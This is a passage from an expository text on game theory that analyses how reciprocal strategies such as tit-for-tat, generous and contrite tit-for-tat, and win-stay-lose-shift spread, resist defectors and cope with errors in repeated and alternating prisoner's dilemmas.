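Once δ is high enough, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Ueda (2021) summarises this general result, the folk theorem, in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*. Its stronger form is that subgame-perfect equilibria can produce any individually rational payoffs, meaning payoffs no worse than a player could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure at least P by defecting, so any achievable pair of average payoffs that are both above P can occur in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

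Such an equilibrium can be quite unfair. Suppose that Ann cooperates in every round and Bob in two rounds out of three, and that any departure from this schedule makes both defect for good. With Axelrod's payoffs, Ann averages 2 points a round and Bob 3.67. Ann is most tempted to defect in the round just before the one in which Bob is due to defect. At δ = 0.75, defecting then would bring her 8 points in all, slightly less than the 8.1 she gets by keeping to the schedule, because she would get only 1 point in each later round.

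The rules that support full cooperation vary just as much, and TFT's immediate retaliation is only one option among many. Axelrod proved that a rule resists every lone newcomer if it defects whenever the newcomer's score has grown too large, and that it can cooperate or defect the rest of the time. The score is too large if the newcomer could exploit the rule once more and still finish ahead of the established players, even if both sides defected from then on. At δ = 0.9 and with Axelrod's payoffs, a rule that never defects first could let ALLD exploit it six times in a row and start to punish only on the seventh move. ALLD would still finish with 28.7 points, against 30 for a cooperator.

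Axelrod's proof that no rule is best against every partner needs only two opponents. The best reply to ALLD is to defect from the first move, while the best reply to Grim, if δ is above 1/2, is always to cooperate. The best first move therefore depends on the partner's strategy, which the player does not yet know. Ueda also cites an earlier proof that no strategy in the infinitely repeated game is evolutionarily stable, because none is safe from neutral drift. For example, ALLC can spread by chance among TFT players.

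### Being an equilibrium and becoming common

A threshold gives the δ at which cooperation would last if everyone already used the rule, but it does not show how a population would come to use it. ALLD is an equilibrium at every δ. A lone TFT player among defectors earns P − S, or 1 point, less from each of them than they earn from one another, however many rounds the game lasts. A high δ helps reciprocators only when they meet one another, by reducing the share of such meetings they need to outscore defectors.

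The rule with the lowest threshold does not necessarily win. Geng and colleagues simulated players who learn from their own payoffs in the donation game, with δ as the weight they give to future rewards. When players rarely try random moves, Grim and WSLS have the same thresholds as in the table, so Grim can hold in more games than WSLS. But chance variation in the rounds they learned from let players escape ALLD, and they reliably learned WSLS. When players gave great weight to future rewards, even a little random experimenting made Grim unstable.

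## How a few reciprocators spread among defectors

A lone TFT player among defectors loses the first round of every game and never makes up the loss. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, it scores 9 points a game, while defectors score 10 against one another. TFT can spread only if some of its games are with other reciprocators, or if its numbers grow by chance until it is no longer rare.

### Clusters and random mixing

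Let p be the share of a TFT player's games that are with other TFT players, each worth 30 points. Its average score is then 30p + 9(1 − p). If the newcomers are very few, defectors play almost all their games with one another and average 10. TFT does better when:

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, so p > 1/21

A TFT player scores 20 points more than defectors usually do in a game with another reciprocator, and 1 point less in a game with a defector. One game with a reciprocator therefore makes up for twenty with defectors. Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton used this cluster argument in 1981 to explain how cooperation could begin even though a lone newcomer cannot invade a population of ALLD players.

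The argument assumes that TFT players meet one another more often than their numbers would suggest. If everyone mixes at random, p is simply TFT's share of the population, and that share has to be large enough to matter to the defectors too. They now meet some TFT players and take 14 points from each. With a share q of TFT players, TFT does better when:

30q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q), so q > 1/17

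Against a TFT partner, a TFT player now outscores a defector by 16 points, which offsets its losses from only sixteen games against defectors. The two thresholds are close at δ = 0.9 but further apart when games are short.

| δ | Average rounds | Share of a TFT player's games with TFT, in a cluster | TFT's share of the population, random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/5 | never enough |
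| 0.67 | 3 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| 0.997 | 289 | 1/579 | 1/575 |

For the last row, which has the δ of his second tournament, Axelrod writes that one game in a thousand with a fellow reciprocator is enough. His own formula gives about one in 580, which is still very few. The first row, where games last two rounds on average, matters more. A cluster of TFT players can outscore the defectors around it there, but TFT can never outscore defectors once the population mixes freely. TFT players who gain a foothold under these conditions will not take over unless they stay clustered.

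In Axelrod's account, a cluster of reciprocators grows until its members make up a few per cent of the population, after which they no longer need to meet one another more often than they would by chance. This is accurate at δ = 0.9, where the cluster has to reach only 6 per cent. At δ = 0.67, its members would have to keep meeting more often than by chance until they made up a third of the population.

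For the donation game, the random-mixing threshold has a simple general form. Two TFT players earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. TFT earns −c against ALLD, which earns b, and two defectors earn nothing. Setting the average payoffs of the two rules equal gives TFT's threshold share:

x* = c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c))

Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives this formula and notes that the threshold x* is very small when δ is large. If b is 3 and c is 1, x* is 1/18 at δ = 0.9 and 1/2 at δ = 0.5. TFT declines below x* and grows above it, so x* is a tipping point at which the two rules cannot stably coexist.

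Nowak and Sigmund saw a population tip in this way in simulations they began in 1989. They started with a random collection of rules and applied mutation and selection. ALLD soon dominated, because defecting is the best reply to random play. Eventually a small group of players used a rule very close to TFT, and once that group was large enough, the whole population switched from ALLD to TFT.

### Which rules need the smallest cluster

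The thresholds are low because TFT loses little to defectors. Axelrod proved that the rules needing the least clustering are those that best distinguish ALLD from their own kind. Such a rule must eventually cooperate with a partner that has never cooperated, and after that it must never cooperate with ALLD again and always cooperate with its own kind. TFT and Grim both meet these conditions. The round in which a rule first cooperates does not affect how much clustering it needs, because delay reduces the gain from meeting a reciprocator and the loss from meeting a defector in the same proportion.

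GTFT and WSLS do not qualify, because both keep cooperating with ALLD from time to time. The table shows the same calculation for them, with Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9.

| Rule | Score against ALLD | ALLD's score against it | Cluster threshold | Random-mixing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, Grim | 9 | 14 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 6 | 26 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| WSLS | 4.7 | 31.1 | about 1/5 | none |

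Under random mixing, GTFT can grow only once it makes up half the population. WSLS can't grow at any share, because with these payoffs a defector earns more from WSLS players than WSLS players earn from one another. This is why Sigmund writes that WSLS needs a retaliatory rule such as TFT or Grim to displace the defectors first.

### Where clustering comes from

Kinship is the most obvious reason in biology for like to meet like, since relatives often inherit the same behaviour and live near one another. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses a model in which each individual has a fraction r of its interactions with relatives that use the same strategy, and the rest with random members of the population. In a single round of the donation game, a cooperator gains rb through its relatives and loses c, so cooperation spreads if r exceeds c/b. This is Hamilton's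 rule, which biologists usually state with r as genetic relatedness, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. The same algebra applies when something other than kinship makes like meet like.

Axelrod and Hamilton suggest how cooperation could spread from relatives to strangers. An animal often cannot be sure who its relatives are, since paternity may be uncertain and group boundaries unclear. A partner that returns cooperation is more likely to carry the same genes, so an animal that cooperates only with those that reciprocate avoids wasting help on non-relatives. Once animals behave this way, reciprocity can continue among unrelated partners if they are likely enough to meet again.

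Axelrod and Hamilton's example is a sea bass whose members are both male and female. Two fish pair up and take turns laying eggs, which requires more resources than fertilising them, and pairs tend to break up if one fish does less than its share of the laying. The biologist Eric Fischer suggested that the species was once sparser and more inbred, so early partners would have been relatives. That inbreeding is a conjecture, and Axelrod and Hamilton say only that the case fits their argument on first evidence.

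Local interaction can help cooperators spread even without kinship. If individuals interact with their neighbours and also copy them, the users of a successful strategy end up surrounded by one another. Nowak and Sigmund describe a model in which each individual has k neighbours and sometimes adopts a neighbour's strategy, with better-scoring neighbours more likely to be copied. Selection favours unconditional cooperators if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is greater than k, provided that payoffs have only a small effect on copying and the population is much larger than k. These cooperators never retaliate, so the effect comes from locality and not from reciprocity.

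Axelrod finds a similar pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where small units faced the same enemy for long periods. Restraint began locally, for example when both sides fetched their rations at the same hour or when heavy rain made attacks impossible, and units in neighbouring sectors then imitated it. He also suggests that reciprocity in the early United States Congress may have started among members who lodged in the same boarding houses.

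Partner choice can have the same effect. Suppose reciprocators are 1 per cent of a large population. If paired at random, they would meet one another in 1 per cent of their games, so they would have to meet about five times as often as chance to reach 1 in 21 of their games. Axelrod imagines a business school that teaches its students to cooperate first and reciprocate in the firms they join. This benefits the firms if about 5 per cent of their dealings are with other firms run in this way, so the graduates must not scatter too widely.

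Letting players choose their partners does not always help reciprocators, because defectors also gain by seeking them out. A defector scores 14 points with a TFT player and 10 with another defector. Reciprocators therefore need a way to find one another that defectors cannot easily copy.

### How chance carries a lone reciprocator past the threshold

The analysis so far assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In a finite population, a rule that earns slightly less can still gain a few users by chance, as in the earlier example of four players. The formula used there, from Nowak and colleagues, gives the results below for ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs, when payoffs have their full effect on who gets copied.

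| Population | Neutral chance of taking over | Chance for a lone TFT player among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | about 0.0025% |

In the population of 100, TFT earns less than ALLD until it has eight users. It usually dies out before then, but about one time in 24 it takes over, four times as often as a rule with no effect on payoffs would. Nowak and colleagues find that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, the points that a TFT player gives away in the first round go to one of its few competitors. In a very large one, even 6 per cent of the population is many players, and TFT has to reach that number while selection acts against it.

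Under weak selection, when payoffs matter little, the condition becomes much simpler. A lone newcomer's rule must pass through every stage i, from 1 to N − 1 users. Early stages count more in the formula for ρ because the payoff ratio at the first stage, r₁, appears in every product, while the ratio at the last stage appears in only one. Under weak selection, the newcomer's advantage at stage i therefore has weight N − i, and the average stage under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Since the payoff difference changes linearly with the number of newcomers, selection favours the newcomer exactly when its rule would be ahead at that average stage.

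Under the one-third rule for large populations, if each of two rules is the best reply to itself, selection favours a lone newcomer's rule replacing the other when the newcomer's threshold share is below 1/3. With Axelrod's payoffs, Nowak and colleagues calculate that for selection to favour TFT replacing defectors, games must average more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a large population. The large-population figure agrees with the threshold of 1/3 at δ = 0.67 in the first table. With only two players, no number of rounds is enough, because the TFT player has no one to cooperate with.

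"Favoured" here means only that the chance of taking over is better than 1/N, so most lone reciprocators still fail. The rule also holds only when selection is weak relative to population size. In the population of 2,000, the threshold of 1/17 is far below 1/3, yet TFT has only about a twentieth of the neutral chance, because full-strength selection acts against it for more than a hundred steps. Nowak and colleagues show that, for any fixed strength of selection, the chance of replacing a strategy like ALLD falls towards zero as the population grows. Reciprocators therefore still need clusters to spread in large populations under strong selection.

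Nowak distinguishes three levels of success for TFT against ALLD in the donation game. Each corresponds to a limit on the threshold x*, and substituting the formula for x* into that limit gives a condition on b/c.

| Limit on x* | Condition | b/c needed at δ = 0.5 | b/c needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x* < 1 | b/c > 1/δ | 2 | 1.11 |
| x* < 1/2 | b/c > (2 − δ)/δ | 3 | 1.22 |
| x* < 1/3 | b/c > (3 − 2δ)/δ | 4 | 1.33 |

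The first condition, which restates TFT's threshold for δ, makes TFT evolutionarily stable against ALLD but does not help it become common. Under the second, TFT is risk-dominant, meaning that it spreads whenever it starts as at least half of the population. Under the third, TFT is advantageous, meaning that under weak selection a single TFT player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a large population of defectors. The first and third thresholds are far apart in short games. At δ = 0.5, an established TFT population can resist ALLD when the benefit is twice the cost, but selection favours a single TFT player only when the benefit is four times the cost.

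### Whether defectors can return the same way

Defectors can't use clusters to retake a population of reciprocators. Axelrod proved that if no single newcomer can invade a rule that never defects first, no cluster can either, and he and Hamilton conclude that "the gear wheels of social evolution have a ratchet." With his payoffs and δ = 0.9, TFT players average 30, while defectors in a TFT population average 10p + 14(1 − p), where p is now the share of their games with one another. Defectors therefore score at most 14, when they never meet one another, and clustering lowers their average. Other newcomers can't invade TFT by clustering either, because two players with the same rule can't average more than R a round as long as 2R exceeds T + S.

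The proof assumes that no single newcomer can invade, which is true of TFT with these payoffs only when δ is at least 2/3. Axelrod also writes that a rule safe from single newcomers can resist clusters "no matter how large", but this is true only while the newcomers remain a negligible part of the established players' surroundings. With random mixing at δ = 0.9, TFT declines if defectors make up more than 16/17 of the population, while at δ = 0.67 two thirds would be enough.

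Chance can also help a defector take over. In the population of four, a lone defector among three TFT players takes over with probability 0.157, well below the neutral 0.25, and in the population of 100 the probability is negligible. But these results are for ten-round games. The one-third rule, applied in the other direction, implies that selection favours a lone defector's takeover when x* is above 2/3, which in the donation game means that b/c is below (3 − δ)/(2δ). At δ = 0.5 this limit is 2.5, while TFT is evolutionarily stable against ALLD once b/c exceeds 2. When b/c is between 2 and 2.5, a large TFT population is therefore evolutionarily stable, yet under weak selection a lone defector is more likely to replace it than a neutral mutant would be.

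The ratchet thus holds against clusters of rare defectors, and against chance when games are long or the benefit of cooperation is high. It does not protect against a two-step invasion, in which unconditional cooperators spread by chance among TFT players and defectors then exploit those cooperators.

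## What mistakes do to each rule

The thresholds for δ and cluster size apply to players that always make the move they intend. Without mistakes, TFT, GTFT and WSLS earn the same payoff when each plays a copy of itself, because all three cooperate in every round, but even a small error rate makes their payoffs differ.

### One accidental defection

Two players, A and B, use the same rule and cooperate until A defects by accident in the third round. The table shows their moves if neither makes another mistake, with the accident in bold.

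| Rule | A's moves | B's moves |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C **D** C D C D | C C C D C D C |
| GTFT, if B retaliates and A forgives | C C **D** C C C C | C C C D C C C |
| WSLS | C C **D** D C C C | C C C D C C C |

If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this. If the player who is about to retaliate cooperates by accident, both return to steady cooperation, but it is equally likely that the other player defects by accident, and then both keep defecting until someone slips again.

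GTFT ends the exchange of defections by chance. With q = 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so an accident leads to 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 defections on average, including the accident itself. B may forgive at once, or the exchange may last several rounds.

WSLS always recovers the same way, after one round of mutual defection. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) gives the same sequences for TFT and WSLS, and finds that WSLS cannot recover this way when the players take turns moving.

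### The long-run cost

Over a long game, slips keep arriving, and the average payoff depends on how much of the time a pair spends recovering from them. For reactive rules a short formula gives the answer. Let p and q now be the chances that a player actually cooperates after the partner's C and after the partner's D, with errors included. If two copies of the rule each cooperate in a share s of rounds, then a player's next move is C with probability p in a share s of cases and with probability q in the rest:

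s = ps + q(1 − s), so s = q/(1 − p + q)

For TFT, p is 1 − ε and q is ε. The formula gives ε/2ε, or one half, however small the error rate is.

The reason is that A's move answers B's last move, which answered A's move before that. The moves of a pair therefore form two separate chains, one made up of A's odd-numbered moves and B's even-numbered ones, and the other of the remaining moves. With TFT, each chain repeats the same move until a slip switches it from C to D or back. Both switches are equally likely, so each chain spends half its time on D. Sigmund (2009), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, proves that when both players use reactive rules, their moves in any one round are independent, and gives the payoff that follows:

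average payoff = s²R + s(1 − s)(T + S) + (1 − s)²P

When two TFT players meet, all four outcomes are equally common, so with Axelrod's payoffs each player earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

For GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 1/3 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates, p, is 0.99. The chance of cooperating after a defection is 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3, or 0.337. The long-run rate of cooperation is therefore s = 0.337/0.347 = 0.971, and the average payoff is 2.97.

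The formula does not cover WSLS, which also depends on the player's own last move, but we can count its loss from the table of moves. Two cooperators earn 6 points a round between them. When one player in a WSLS pair makes a mistake, the pair earns 5 points in that round and 2 in the next, so it loses 5 points in total. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the pair makes about one mistake every fifty rounds, so each player loses an average of 0.05 points a round.

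| Rule against itself, ε = 0.01 | Defections per slip, including the slip | Cooperation rate | Points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 99% | 2.99 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 97% | 2.97 |
| WSLS | 3 | 97% | 2.95 |
| TFT | continue until another slip | 50% | 2.25 |
| Grim | continue until both slip together | 1.5% | 1.04 |

Grim can support cooperation in shorter games than any other rule if nobody makes mistakes. With mistakes, it earns hardly more than ALLD, because cooperation resumes only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round.

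GTFT and WSLS defect equally often, but two of the three defections under WSLS fall in the same round. With Axelrod's payoffs, a pair loses 1 point in a round with one defector and 4 points in a round with two. In the donation game, every defection reduces the pair's total by b − c whenever it happens, so the two rules would earn the same.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, established that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces TFT's performance. He modelled the game as a Markov chain, in which the chances of each outcome depend only on the last one, and concluded that two TFT players earn no more than players who choose at random. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked this by simulating 500-round matches at noise levels between 0 and 1. TFT averaged the same against a copy of itself as against a player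 who cooperated at random half the time. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, also found that slight noise reduces TFT's cooperation from 100 to 50 per cent.

"Arbitrarily low" is true only of very long games. Two TFT players who start by cooperating each cooperate in round n with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they cooperate on 95 per cent of moves over ten rounds and on 65 per cent over 151 rounds, the average length of a game in Axelrod's second tournament. Long games make TFT's threat more effective, but they also allow more time for mistakes to reduce cooperation. Sigmund points out that letting δ go to 1 and then ε to 0 gives a different result from taking the limits in the opposite order.

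The figure of one half also depends on slips happening in both directions. Someone who wants to help may fail for lack of money, but someone who refuses is unlikely to help by accident. If only cooperation can fail, the chance of cooperating after a defection is zero for TFT, and so is s. Each chain of moves eventually switches to D, and no accident switches it back. GTFT can return to cooperation without such accidents, and still cooperates 97 per cent of the time at an error rate of 1 per cent.

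### How generous a rule can safely be

More forgiving rules recover from accidents faster, and ALLC recovers fastest, but a partner can exploit a rule that forgives too readily. Here, a level of generosity is safe if no partner can earn more than R a round by deliberately defecting. In a very long game against GTFT, ignoring slips for now, there are two plans to check.

A partner that always defects earns T when GTFT forgives and P when it does not, so this plan fails to beat cooperation if:

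qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

A partner that alternates between D and C earns T in one round. In the next it cooperates, and earns R if GTFT forgives and S if it does not. Alternating fails if:

T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

The greatest safe q is the smaller of the two limits. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/2 and 1/3, so GTFT may forgive at most one defection in three. In the donation game both limits equal 1 − c/b. The second plan adds nothing there because the payoffs are additive, meaning that each player's move adds a fixed amount whatever the other does. Lesigang and colleagues explain that with additive payoffs an unconditional rule is always among the best replies to a reactive one, so comparing ALLC with ALLD is enough. Axelrod's payoffs are not additive, and checking only ALLD with them would allow too much forgiveness.

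When GTFT forgives at the limit, its partner in the donation game earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so a player who wants to reward cooperation has to forgive somewhat less often. The player loses little by doing so, because even a little forgiveness recovers most of the payoff lost to mistakes. With Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent, a rule that forgives one defection in ten earns 2.91 points a round against itself. Its gain over TFT is about nine tenths of the gain GTFT makes by forgiving one in three.

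Mistakes also lower the limit on forgiveness. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that in a long donation game, cooperating with a reactive partner is worthwhile only if p − q, the amount by which a player's cooperation raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round, is greater than c/b. This is because each extra cooperative move costs c and brings back b(p − q). Mistakes make p smaller and q larger, so the partner's response is already weaker before it forgives anything. With errors included, Wolfe and Plotkin's GTFT cooperates with probability 1 − ε after C and 1 − c/b − ε after D.

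### Contrite tit-for-tat

GTFT forgives regardless of who started the defections. Contrite TFT, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, takes this into account. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines it by giving each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always brings good standing. Defecting brings bad standing, unless the player was in good standing and the partner was not. Contrite TFT cooperates except when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

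If A, one of two contrite TFT players, defects by accident, it loses its good standing. In the next round B defects but keeps its good standing, because A provoked it. A cooperates and takes the sucker's payoff without retaliating. Both are then in good standing and cooperate. The moves match the GTFT row in the first table, but here they follow every accidental defection and do not depend on chance. At an error rate of 1 per cent, two contrite TFT players cooperate 98 per cent of the time and earn 2.98 points a round, a little more than GTFT.

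Each player also has good reason to do this. B earns T by retaliating, would earn only R by letting the slip pass, and loses nothing later. If A refuses its punishment and defects again, it earns P now but faces the same punishment in the next round, so accepting is better when δ is at least (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. A deliberate first defection gains nothing when δ is at least 2/3, as with TFT. Under ordinary TFT, however, a player whose partner has slipped would do better not to retaliate. Boerlijst and colleagues cite Sugden's proof that contrite TFT is evolutionarily stable when slips are possible but rare.

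Contrite TFT is as hard for defectors to exploit as TFT. ALLD never regains good standing, so contrite TFT defects against it from the second round on and can invade a population of defectors as easily as TFT can.

All this requires the two players to agree on what happened. Suppose both cooperate in the second round, but A mistakes B's move for a defection.

| Rule | A's moves | B's moves |
|---|---|---|
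| Contrite TFT | C C D C D C | C C C D C D |
| WSLS | C C D D C C | C C C D C C |

A believes that B is in bad standing, so it considers itself justified in defecting in the third round. B has done nothing wrong, so it sees A's defection as unjustified and retaliates in the fourth round. A treats this retaliation as a new offence. Neither believes it has anything to be contrite about, and they alternate as two TFT players would, at 2.5 points a round. WSLS recovers from the misreading as it does from a slip, because it doesn't track who is to blame. GTFT also recovers, because it sometimes forgives a defection whatever the cause.

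Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations that started with only ALLD and in which new rules, some of them using standing, kept appearing. One move in a thousand went wrong. Contrite TFT or its close relatives took over in 79 of 100 runs with T raised to 5.5, and in 71 of 100 with T lowered to 3.5. The errors in these runs were slips, and they conclude that contrite TFT cannot persist if players also misread one another. They describe another rule, Prudent Pavlov, that uses a different record and copes with both kinds of error.

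*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers another remedy, without randomness. It combines TFT with its opposite, a rule that defects after the opponent cooperates and cooperates after the opponent defects. The combination corrects slips and prevents repeated exploitation, again assuming that players see the payoffs correctly.

### Tournaments with noise

In a mixed field, a rule's earnings against itself are only part of its score. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament to see which strategies do well when noise makes it hard to monitor a partner. TFT did rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, which the paper defines as cooperating more than one's partner does. This definition covers many rules besides GTFT, so the result supports generosity in general but not a specific forgiveness probability.

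In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod compared generosity, contrition and WSLS as remedies for random errors in carrying out a choice. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which rules that score well become more common from one generation to the next. Generous TFT was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite TFT was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. WSLS was not robust.

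If contrite TFT defects by mistake against ordinary TFT, it accepts one retaliation and both players return to cooperation. If TFT defects by mistake, contrite TFT retaliates, TFT copies the retaliation, and contrite TFT treats this as a new provocation. Contrition therefore repairs a player's own mistakes but repairs the partner's only if the partner is contrite too. Generosity repairs both, which is an advantage among rules that make no allowance for noise.

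With Axelrod's payoffs and no mistakes, ALLD can earn as much against WSLS as a cooperator would. With an error rate of 1 per cent, ALLD earns more, averaging 2.985 points a round against WSLS, while two WSLS players average 2.951 each. Wu and Axelrod's verdict on WSLS might be different if the temptation payoff, T, were lower.

Generosity did not win everywhere. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with noise, and the winner cooperated less than the average entrant. They take this as support for an earlier finding that, under noise, cooperating slightly less than the rest of the field is a good predictor of success.

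Another approach is to judge each defection separately. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program designed to distinguish accidental defections from intended ones. In a noisy tournament of 165 programs in 2005, it was the best entry that did not belong to a team of programs working together. The method depends on the partner behaving regularly enough for an accident to stand out.

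### Generosity among defectors

Molander writes that some unconditional generosity repairs TFT without exposing a player to exploitation. Boerlijst and colleagues find that GTFT and WSLS do very poorly among defectors and need another rule, which they call a catalyser, to create a cooperative environment first. The two statements are compatible. When generosity is below the safe limit, a partner cannot gain by switching from cooperation to defection, so a partner that seeks the highest payoff will cooperate. But a partner that defects regardless still takes points from GTFT every time GTFT forgives.

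With Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent, TFT averages 1.02 points a round against ALLD in a long game. GTFT with q = 1/3 averages 0.69, while ALLD earns 2.36 against it. Compared with a TFT player who meets defectors and other TFT players, a GTFT player who meets defectors and other GTFT players loses about a third of a point in each round with a defector and gains 0.72 in each round with its own kind. GTFT therefore scores higher unless more than about 69 per cent of its partners are defectors. A rule that forgives one defection in ten scores only a tenth of a point less than TFT against ALLD, and stays ahead of TFT until defectors are about 87 per cent of its partners. But a generous rule can score higher than TFT in a population with defectors and still score lower than the defectors, who earn more against it than against TFT.

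*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) treats the problem more generally and finds that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. It also finds that noise can raise the scores of some nice strategies. Timmermans finds the same trade-off in simulations, where the most forgiving rules cooperate best with copies of themselves under noise but are also the easiest to exploit. Changing the payoffs to favour cooperation makes these rules more stable, as the limit 1 − c/b would suggest, because a larger benefit allows more forgiveness.

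### How much noise reciprocity can bear

There is also an error rate beyond which it no longer pays to cooperate with a reciprocator at all. A player who cooperates with TFT raises TFT's chance of cooperating in the next round from ε to 1 − ε, a difference of 1 − 2ε. In the donation game, cooperating therefore pays only if:

δ(1 − 2ε)b > c, or ε < ½(1 − c/(δb))

In very long games, the highest error rate reciprocity can withstand is 33 per cent when b/c is 3, 17 per cent when it is 1.5, and less than 5 per cent when it is 1.1. At δ = 0.9, the first two limits fall to 31 and 13 per cent. When only attempts to cooperate can fail, Sigmund gives a condition with 1 − ε in place of 1 − 2ε, which doubles the error rate reciprocity can withstand.

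Well before that point, noise uses up the room for generosity. The next table shows the highest safe probability of forgiveness for b/c = 3 in a very long game, and how often two players who use it cooperate.

| Error rate | Greatest safe forgiveness | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 98.5% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 85% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 70% |
| 30% | 0.17 | 55% |
| 33.3% | 0 | 50% |

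At 33.3 per cent no forgiveness is safe, and the generous rule has turned back into TFT.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the best reply to TFT in a very long game is to cooperate all the time if the error rate is below about 22 per cent. Between 22 and 32 per cent, the best reply is to alternate, defecting after each cooperation and cooperating after each defection. Above 32 per cent, it is to defect always. Both thresholds are high error rates. At 1 per cent, a player who always tries to cooperate (ALLC) earns 2.96 points a round against TFT, while a second TFT player earns 2.25. At low noise, TFT therefore still rewards cooperation but is a poor reply to itself, and ALLC can gain ground in a population of TFT players by earning more rather than by chance.

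## Moving in turns instead of at the same time

When one move in a hundred goes wrong, two WSLS players who move at the same time cooperate 97 per cent of the time. If they take turns, they cooperate only half the time, no more often than two TFT players do.

### The alternating game

In the alternating game, players take turns deciding whether to help, and each learns of the other's last move before making its own. Sigmund shows that two consecutive turns, one for each player, add up to one round of the donation game.

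Axelrod's payoffs do not fit the alternating game. They make the value of a move depend on the partner's move in the same round, but a continuous series of turns cannot be divided naturally into rounds. The examples below use b = 3 and c = 1.

When players take turns, a memory-one rule still depends on the player's own last move and the partner's last move. If A moves first, A bases its fourth move on both players' third moves, while B bases its fourth on its own third move and A's fourth. In the simultaneous game, both would respond to the same pair of moves. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, point out that this difference makes it harder for the players to coordinate on cooperation.

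### One mistake between players who take turns

The next table shows what happens after A makes a single mistake, in bold, on its second move. Firm-but-Fair is the memory-one rule with cooperation probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 1. It defects only if it cooperated on its last move and its partner has since defected.

| Rule | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
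| TFT | C | C | **D** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | **D** | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Firm-but-Fair | C | C | **D** | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |

WSLS cooperates when the two players' last moves match. In the simultaneous game, both players respond to the same mismatch and so recover together. In the alternating game, if A defects, B retaliates before A moves again. Both last moves are then D, so A cooperates. B's D doesn't match A's new C, so B defects again. A's C doesn't match B's D either, so A defects too. The players' moves, taken in order, keep repeating the pattern D, D, C.

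A second mistake ends the pattern only if it comes on the move right after a C, which is one move in three. Because any mistake ends full cooperation but only a third of those made during the pattern restore it, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating fully and three quarters in the pattern, where a third of the moves are cooperative. The overall cooperation rate is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or one half, however rare mistakes are.

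If one of two Firm-but-Fair players, A, defects by mistake, they return to cooperation after two defections. B retaliates once, A accepts this and cooperates, and B then cooperates too, because it has just defected and A is cooperating again. The same rule recovers badly in the simultaneous game, where the players take turns defecting after a mistake, as two TFT players do, until another mistake by either one restores cooperation.

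| Rule against itself, ε = 0.01 | Cooperation rate, moving together | Cooperation rate, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 50% | 50% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 97% | 97% |
| WSLS | 97% | 50% |
| Firm-but-Fair | about 75% | 98% |

The 75 per cent is still well above TFT's rate. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reviews simulations in which players move at the same time and sometimes make mistakes. In these simulations, Firm-but-Fair and WSLS displace TFT whenever TFT becomes common. A rule that cooperates only after mutual defection then invades Firm-but-Fair and WSLS.

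TFT and GTFT have the same rates in both columns because each reactive player's long-run share of cooperation satisfies the same equation whether the players move together or in turns. In the donation game, those shares determine the payoffs. Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, report this equality for reactive rules in general and note that the sequence of moves can still differ. After one slip, two TFT players who move together take turns defecting, while two who move in turns both keep defecting.

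### The first simulations

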